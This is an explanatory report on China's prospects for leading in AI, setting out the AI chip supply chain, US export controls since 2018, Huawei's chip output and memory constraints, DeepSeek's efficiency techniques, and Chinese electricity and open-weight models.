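# Could China lead in AI, and what would it do with the lead? Domestic control, military power and Taiwan

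## Background: AI chips, export controls and Taiwan's place in the supply chain

American and Chinese firms build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power used to create and run such models, and most of that is American. Since 2018 the US government has tried to slow China down by restricting what Chinese firms can buy, first a machine for making chips and later the chips themselves. Analysts disagree about whether these restrictions can stop China from overtaking the United States, and about how the Chinese state would use a lead at home and in its armed forces. They also disagree about whether making most of the world's advanced AI chips puts Taiwan in more danger or less.

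### Four meanings of a lead

"Leading in AI" can mean having the best models, particularly the best frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It can also mean having the most compute (computing power for training and running AI), or using AI most widely in business and public services, or in the armed forces. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

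China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it is behind the United States when closed models are also counted. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model called Kimi K3, and British and American government evaluators tested how well it could exploit software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it beat every earlier open-weight model but fell well short of the best closed American ones. Chinese open-weight models have also spread widely. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that developers and researchers in both China and the United States had adopted them.

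China is far behind in compute by any measure, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 may itself have depended on American hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models.

### Why AI needs so much compute

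Developers use compute at two stages. In the first, training, they run enormous amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its parameters to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips working at once, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and part of their capacity sits idle while they wait for data.

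Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but every question requires more. The chip first processes the user's input, which is mostly arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's parameters from memory as it goes. The second step depends heavily on how fast the memory can deliver data, which matters a good deal for China, for reasons explained below.

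More compute has tended to give better models. Researchers call this pattern "scaling laws", though it has only been observed in past training runs and may not continue. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes American officials following this research closely before they wrote the 2022 chip restrictions. The article also notes that newer "reasoning" models use much more compute when they answer, so a country short of chips might train a good model but struggle to serve it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had to limit access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably for this reason.

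A country's compute depends on how many chips it has and how much each can do. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or an average of about four per chip. The conversion compares theoretical performance and leaves out memory and software, which also affect what a chip achieves in use.

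### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia, based in California, designs AI chips but owns no fabs, the factories that make them. For its Blackwell generation, Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software and send the files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for manufacturing.

TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Afterwards, TSMC cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The dies that do the calculating are called logic dies.

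The number of transistors that fit on a die depends on the process node, the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as "7 nanometre" (nm, or billionths of a metre) once referred to the size of features on the chip, but they no longer do, and the Congressional Research Service notes that no industry standard governs them. A smaller number still implies a better chip, but transistor density is a more reliable comparison. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre.

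Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines, and each costs more than $100 million. The older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine lines in one exposure. But a fab can split a complicated pattern into several simpler ones and expose them one after another. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that TSMC used this technique, called multi-patterning, for its early 7 nm chips. The extra steps slow production, add cost and make errors more likely.

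The logic dies also need memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies stacked vertically, which fits a lot of capacity into a small space beside the logic. South Korea's SK Hynix leads the world in HBM, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. Its main rivals are Samsung, also South Korean, and the American company Micron.

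The logic and memory are joined in a separate, difficult manufacturing step called advanced packaging. They sit together on an interposer, a thin base, usually of silicon, whose thousands of tiny wires carry data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board could. A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so Blackwell uses packaging to join two dies to eight stacks of HBM. TSMC does the packaging as well as making the logic dies, so Nvidia depends on one Taiwanese company for two of the hardest steps in the supply chain.

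Server makers then build the packaged chips into racks, which data-centre operators install in large numbers. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that they can work almost as one machine. Epoch AI estimates that a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, costs roughly $40,000.

### China's version of the chain

China has a company for each main step in making AI chips. Huawei designs them under the name Ascend, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) fabricates them, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is trying to supply the memory.

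Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until American rules ended the relationship in 2020. But according to AI Frontiers, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei until 2024, and a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Huawei's next chip is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of the original schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

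SMIC has no EUV machines. Its best process, N+3, is a third-generation 7 nm process. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, took apart a Huawei phone chip to examine N+3. They found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6, a process now several generations old, by pushing multi-patterning very hard and accepting higher costs and a less mature process. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, from the competing laboratory TechInsights, places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. By Epoch AI's figures, N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's N3P.

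China's chipmakers also rely mostly on foreign machines. SMIC made its 7 nm chips on DUV equipment that it had stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), Chinese toolmakers supplied more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and for packaging. The article also relays reports that a state-owned company will build about five advanced DUV machines in 2026, compared with the 130 or so that ASML installs in a typical year. A Chinese EUV prototype generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not printed any wafers.

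CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, also for SemiAnalysis, estimate that only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers a month it could process at the end of 2025 went to HBM, and that this will rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production at present. The design of the Ascend 950 supports this view, because one version uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM. That version is suited to the arithmetic-heavy first part of inference and much less to the second.

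### The export controls since 2018

Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods to certain buyers. The US Commerce Department writes the American rules. Its stated aims are to slow China's development of advanced chips and AI and to keep both from China's military. Under the foreign direct product rule, the department can require a licence for goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. This rule allowed Washington to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. For machines made by Dutch and Japanese companies, Washington has relied more on persuading their governments to pass their own rules.

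The first row of this outline follows AI Frontiers and the others mainly the Congressional Research Service, whose account runs to 2 December 2026.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Washington presses the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC. The Dutch government blocks the sale, and China does not get the machine it would have received in 2019. |
| 2020 | The United States requires a licence from any firm that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei. |
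| October 2022 | New rules cover advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, for China as a whole. Nvidia designs slower chips that fall just below the limits. |
| 2023–24 | Washington tightens the limits to catch those slower chips. Japan and the Netherlands begin to require licences for more chipmaking machines, including ASML's better DUV models. |
| December 2024 | The United States adds HBM and further chipmaking tools, and puts 140 more Chinese and China-linked entities on its restricted list. |
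| April–August 2025 | The Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and then allows it in return for 15% of the proceeds. |
| December 2025–January 2026 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department replaces its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. |
| November 2026 | New rules address Chinese firms' remote use of American chips in foreign data centres and require licences for chips going to five countries, among them Malaysia and Singapore. |

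Washington has only partly loosened the controls. It now licenses the H200, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell, but still withholds Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips, and the bars on HBM and EUV machines remain. In 2014, before any of the measures in the table, the Chinese government adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Some critics argue that the controls pushed China towards self-reliance. The controls may have added to that effort, but they did not start it.

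### Taiwan's political status

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, has its own elected government and armed forces. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but claims it as part of its territory. It says it prefers peaceful unification but has not renounced the use of force. Only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The United States has recognised the government in Beijing since 1979, while keeping unofficial ties with Taiwan and selling it weapons. It has traditionally left open whether it would fight to defend the island.

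## The case that China can take the lead

Most people who think China can take the lead in AI accept that it is short of good chips. They argue that China is ahead or close behind in the other things AI needs, and that these strengths can make up for the shortage until Chinese chips improve. The best-known of them, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Within hours he softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind America", in a statement printed in Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

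Huang wants to sell chips to China, and in 2025 he told CNBC that he expected that market to reach about $50 billion within two or three years (Fortune, 2025). When he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of endangering national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026). Still, most of his claims can be checked against other people's figures, and some of them hold up.

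### Forecasts from Beijing and from Bloomberg

In January 2026 several of China's leading AI scientists met at Tsinghua University in Beijing and discussed whether a Chinese company could overtake the leading American companies in AI within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had just become chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, thought this was possible. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he said China would need better chipmaking, wider use of AI by businesses and more basic research to get there.

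Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance below 20%, and called even 20% "very optimistic". Tang Jie, who founded the start-up Zhipu (Z.ai), said the gap with the United States might be widening, partly because American companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Liu notes in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Tang's company had gone public in Hong Kong that month. He had good commercial reasons to sound more confident, which makes his doubts more credible.

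Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, published a more favourable forecast on 28 October 2026. Its analysts expect China to lead the world in 8 of 17 key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models. But they think the best American models may stay slightly ahead of China's, according to 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：到2030年中国将在8个关键行业领先，包括AI大语言模型* (2026), a Chinese news portal's account of the forecast. They see China's strength in cheap AI, thanks to its skill at optimising software, and expect neither country to dominate. A second account, 凤凰网's *美媒彭博智能报告：2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026), adds that they don't expect Chinese AI companies to make profits until a price war ends.

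*AI in China*, by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, takes a similar view and attributes China's progress to government support and efficient use of computing. It concludes that export controls may hinder that progress but will not stop it.

### Electricity and construction

China had 4,040 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of June 2026, 10.8% more than a year before, according to official data in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). Global Times' *China ranks first globally in electricity generating capacity* (2026) puts China's capacity at about 1.7 times that of the United States and the European Union combined. In 2025 China added about 550 GW, roughly ten times the 53 GW added in the United States, according to *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

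Abundant power can partly compensate for poor chips. A less efficient chip uses more electricity for the same calculation, but this matters less where electricity is cheap. According to Windows Central's *China is going to win the AI race*, Huang said in his Financial Times interview that Chinese energy subsidies help companies run domestic chips that use more power than Nvidia's.

American companies, by contrast, can build a data centre in one or two years but often wait several more for a grid connection. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says energy is the weakest of the main American inputs to AI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, warned in a speech that the country would lose the AI race without rapid growth in its electricity supply (The National, 2025).

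China is also building large computing centres with its own chips. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a feature in the state newspaper Global Times, reports on a visit to a cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors. It claims the cluster could meet 5 to 10% of Chinese demand if used only for inference, but does not explain where this estimate comes from.

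China's capacity figures somewhat overstate how much power it can generate. Wind and solar, which generate only when the weather allows, made up about 80% of the capacity it added in 2025, according to an industry report carried in Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*. In the first half of 2026, the average Chinese power plant ran for 1,392 hours, or about a third of the time. China still has the advantage over the United States, though. Its thermal plants, mostly coal, have a capacity of just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). They could meet nearly all of China's record peak demand of 1,551 GW, set in July 2026, on their own.

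The stronger objection is that electricity is useless for AI without chips. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build data centres, many far from customers or poorly suited to what AI companies needed.

Demand has grown a great deal since, and by June 2026 it exceeded the supply of AI chips in China, according to an analyst quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Some of the idle halls may have found users, but others may still be empty despite the shortage, because a company that wants thousands of modern chips working together has little use for a remote building full of older ones. For now China cannot fully use its advantage in electricity, which would become much more valuable if the supply of chips grew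 quickly.

### Researchers

Huang often says that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. The closest check is a count by the think tank MacroPolo of authors at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Among the top researchers in its 2022 data, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States. Huang's figure is therefore about right for the share who came from China, but much too high for the share who worked there. That second share had more than doubled since 2019, however, and may well have risen further since 2022.

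China may no longer need American universities to train its best people. More than half of the researchers behind the breakthrough at DeepSeek, the company that made the R1 model, had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis that Ostrovsky cites. The United States has also made it harder for skilled foreign workers to enter by imposing a $100,000 visa fee.

Chinese researchers doubt that talent is enough. Yao told the Beijing meeting that China had plenty of able people but too few who would take risks on a new approach. Tang was more hopeful about researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s, provided that companies free them from the constant pressure to ship products. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models, so even a brilliant team can test fewer ideas if it has few chips.

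### Getting more from fewer chips

DeepSeek is also the standard example of Chinese engineers building strong models with less computing power. According to its technical report, it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are slower versions of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million in rent. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of owning the chips, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. The training run was still very small for a model of that quality.

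Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more is always active. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about 5.5%, for each token.

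Each active parameter requires roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would need about 1.34 trillion, eighteen times as many. The real gain is smaller, because a conventional model of that size would probably also be better than V3.

The design also doesn't save much memory. The chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, because the model may use any of them for the next token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight H100s can store. This is a problem for China, which is short of memory.

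DeepSeek introduced a second technique, sparse attention, in an experimental model in September 2025. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Normally the model compares the token with all of them, so producing one more token at the end of a 100,000-token text takes 100,000 comparisons. DeepSeek's version first gives every earlier token a quick relevance score, then makes the full comparison with only the 2,048 that score highest. The scoring still takes some computation, and the model can miss something important, but processing long documents takes far less computation overall.

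The third technique is low-precision arithmetic. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers occupy and the data the chip has to move, and Nvidia's chips of that generation do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up over a long training run and spoil the model, so DeepSeek limited them by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

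The chip shortage probably encouraged work of this kind. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models and running them more cheaply. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove that the controls caused the shift.

Efficiency is hard to turn into a lead because competitors can copy it. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can use them on many more chips. Google researchers were already applying mixture of experts, which was not a Chinese invention, to language models in 2017. At the Beijing meeting, Lin said that American labs had between ten and a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that serving customers took up most of what Chinese companies had, leaving little for research. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's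 problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models, which a later section examines.

So efficiency can keep Chinese companies close behind, and it can make their models cheap to run, which the Bloomberg Intelligence forecast relies on. It is less clear how efficiency would put them ahead of competitors that have the same techniques and more hardware.

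### Open-weight models

Chinese companies have been more willing than American ones to publish open-weight models. Alibaba had published more than 400 open Qwen models by early 2026 and counted over a billion downloads. Liu reports that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025.

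Supporters of the strategy expect this popularity to lead to better models. Outside developers adapt open models to their own tasks at their own expense. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that other people had modified and found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, though the advantage shrank for larger models.

American policy seems to have increased Chinese interest in open models. Around the main US policy moves, weekly copying of language-model code on GitHub rose by 0.143 copies per project on the Chinese side and by 0.012 on the American side. The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large, but it was only one extra copy per project every seven weeks.

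Openness also has defensive uses. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese AI company, people who had already downloaded its models could keep using them. And Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so a company that gives its model away may not lose much revenue.

That last point is also the main weakness of the strategy, because free downloads bring in no money for chips. OpenRouter's customers are also not typical of the market, since many large businesses buy directly from American companies. Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of Chinese models in US patents, although researchers at American companies often discuss them in papers. The team suspects that companies use the models more than they like to admit in a legal document. Even so, being the most popular free option does not mean that China has the best model.

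### Whether export controls backfire

Huang's most distinctive argument is that American restrictions are helping China's chip industry. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them. Once Washington restricted the supply, they had to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers. Those sales pay for the next generation of chips. They also bring in customers who find faults and write software for the chips. Huawei badly needs that software because most AI developers have built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Huang as saying in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development".

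Sales figures support part of this. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. DeepSeek trained its early models on Nvidia hardware but has supported Huawei's chips since its V4 model, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026).

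But Huang exaggerates the damage to his own company. He said in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero", while IDC put it at 34%. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* points out that he was talking only about direct sales to Chinese customers, which may explain some of the difference. Estimates of this market also vary widely. The brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia would have about 8% of it in 2026 and Huawei about 50%.

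Beijing's drive for its own chip industry is older than the controls, which is the usual reply to Huang. Jin and colleagues point out that technological self-reliance was already a priority in the national plan for 2016 to 2020. But by Huang's account, Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls. If that is roughly right, years of official encouragement had done very little to change what Chinese companies bought, and the restrictions gave them a reason to switch that the government had not.

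After Washington relented on the H200, Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips instead, which complicates Huang's argument. The Chinese government is now protecting Huawei's market itself, so lifting the remaining American controls might not win much of it back. There is no way to know whether Beijing did this only because the controls had made it wary of depending on Nvidia, or would have done it anyway as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough.

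A protected market is also less useful to a company that cannot make enough chips to supply it. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Huawei's increase replaced at most about half of them. Huawei has plenty of buyers but too little memory and manufacturing capacity, which other controls still restrict. The argument that the controls backfire is therefore stronger against limits on selling finished chips than against limits on what is needed to make them.

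### The record in electric cars, solar panels and batteries

When Yao argued in Beijing that a Chinese company could take the lead, he pointed to electric cars. Foreign companies had led that industry, and China overtook them within a few years. The International Energy Agency estimated that China made more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024 and over three-quarters of the batteries sold. In 2022 it estimated that China's share of every stage of solar-panel manufacturing was above 80%. In each case the government supported the industry for years, many domestic companies competed fiercely on price, and production grew until foreign rivals could not match the cost.

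AI has some of the same features, including state support and a price war. But China built up these other industries while it could buy the equipment it needed. Its solar companies, for instance, equipped their early factories with German and American machines, whereas no one will sell China an EUV machine. In solar panels and batteries, the advantage also goes to whoever can make a fairly settled product most cheaply, while the best AI model of one year can be outdated by the next. Yao conceded that China, though very good at catching up with Western technology and then improving on it, had yet to show that it could originate the next big change.

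China's chip industry may be a better guide than its car industry. Like the car industry, it has had years of strong government backing, but it is still well behind. The Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect China to lead the world in electric cars and energy storage in 2030, but they do not expect it to be self-sufficient in chips by then.

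## The case that a shortage of chips will keep China behind

Many who expect China to stay behind agree that it has plenty of electricity and good researchers. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even considers China equal or superior to the United States in everything AI needs except computing power. But he thinks this gap is too large for China's other strengths to make up, and that it will keep growing as long as the United States and its allies withhold their best chipmaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published his analysis in December 2025, shortly after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. McGuire wrote it partly to argue against that decision.

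Other American analysts take a similar view. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that the constraint will tighten, because training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and a frontier model might need millions by 2030. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also takes this view, and published its own outlook for 2028 in May 2026.

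Some of those making this case have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would be harder to beat if they had more chips. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which wrote most of the current controls. But his performance figures come from Huawei and Nvidia, and anyone can repeat his calculations.

### Performance times quantity

McGuire multiplied the number of chips Nvidia and Huawei each make by the chips' performance, which he took from the companies' roadmaps. Nvidia presented its roadmap in March 2025. Eric Xu (2025) presented Huawei's that September in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to the company's annual conference.

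The number of chips is harder to establish because Huawei's production figures are not public. McGuire therefore considered two cases. His median case uses the highest public estimates he found, and his aggressive case doubles them. He assumed Nvidia would grow 50% a year, which is slower than it grew in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
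| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | about 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. It falls even though Huawei doubles its chip output, because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them much faster.

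The median case for 2026 is easy to check in H100-equivalents. Huawei makes 500,000 of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and 500,000 of the newer Ascend 950. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI. A 950 is worth about half an H100. So Huawei's output is:

500,000 × 0.76 + 500,000 × 0.5 = 630,000 H100-equivalents

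Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average Nvidia chip of 2026 is worth about 3.9 H100s:

6,750,000 × 3.9 ≈ 26.3 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's share is 630,000 divided by 26.3 million, or 2.4%, in line with McGuire's result.

McGuire seems to have underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000, the same as his aggressive case. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study that calls for tighter controls, had forecast 805,000 three months before he published. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, halfway between his two cases. His conclusion still holds because the gap is so wide that doubling Huawei's output would narrow it only slightly.

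He also writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is correct only if the increase is measured from 2025. He forecasts that Huawei will make 4 million chips in 2027, equal to 2% of Nvidia's output. A hundred times the 800,000 chips of the aggressive case is 80 million, which is 20 times that forecast and so 40% of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on the 2027 forecast would give Huawei twice Nvidia's compute.

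McGuire also notes that the Ascend 950 is less powerful than the 910C, and suspects that SMIC is struggling to make good chips. The 950 is weaker in H100-equivalents, but the comparison depends on the choice of unit. Epoch AI compares chips using an 8-bit format, but the 910C has no built-in support for it, so Epoch AI rates that chip on 16-bit arithmetic, at about 750 trillion operations a second. The 950 does 1,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. A developer who can work at low precision may well get more out of the newer 950.

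McGuire may still be right about SMIC. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its dies measure about 400 square millimetres. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller to avoid throwing too many away.

These comparisons probably overstate Huawei's position in other ways. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, less than its specifications suggest. The United States also has large suppliers besides Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year. China has other chip designers, such as Cambricon, but McGuire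 calculated that 300,000 Cambricon chips would add only about 12% to Huawei's 2025 total.

### Why memory runs out first

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap to 2031 uses the same method with newer figures and examines the supply chain more closely. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the study's uncertainty ranges, the share reaches only 6%.

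Epoch AI bases this estimate on the memory Huawei can get. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the values in the sum above, and comes to roughly Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | a slower type, which CXMT could supply | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smuggling | 330,000 |
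| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative. But if the table is roughly right, chips with Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh of Huawei's compute in 2026. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

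HBM is difficult to make because a manufacturer has to thin the memory dies, run vertical connections through them, and stack eight or more without damaging any. CXMT is still learning to do this in volume, and it has to divert wafers from its ordinary memory business.

Logic dies are less of a problem for now. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of dies. With enough memory, it could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 3.8 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

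Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. This now looks too low, since Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of the year, by IDC's count. They had considered that Huawei might use slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei used it for about half of its production. They were, if anything, too optimistic about Chinese HBM. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for at least 250,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips would require only about half that many stacks, because each chip needs half as many as a 910C.

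Over the next two years, Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem for Huawei and chip performance to become more of one. It divides the gap between the two companies into how much usable HBM each has and how much compute each gets from a gigabyte of it. For chips with Chinese HBM only, the estimates are:

2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the output

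2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the output

So in this forecast, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1%. CXMT catches up a good deal, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that Huawei gains little from it.

The 1% leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory instead of HBM, so it does not cover everything Huawei could make without foreign parts. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has also split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions. If one of them again uses slower memory, Huawei could do better than 1%, though mainly in work that needs less memory speed. Peddie also notes that Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Huawei is unlikely to have invented this, since it has a commercial interest in sounding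 confident.

The performance gap, now about four years, comes largely from the manufacturing process. Nvidia's next process will still fit about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as SMIC's. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in 2028, which would raise its density advantage to nearly fourfold. Huawei does not expect to do this with its AI chips until 2030.

In September 2026, Huawei moved its next AI chip to an earlier date and promised more performance, mostly from larger chips and lower-precision arithmetic. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, considered the new plan a week later and still expected Huawei to be about four years behind until 2030. The lag is three to four years in Epoch AI's full study. Even if the lag in years stays the same, the gap in performance can grow. Nvidia's best chip now does about 7 times as much arithmetic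 as Huawei's, and by 2027 it will do about 17.5 times as much.

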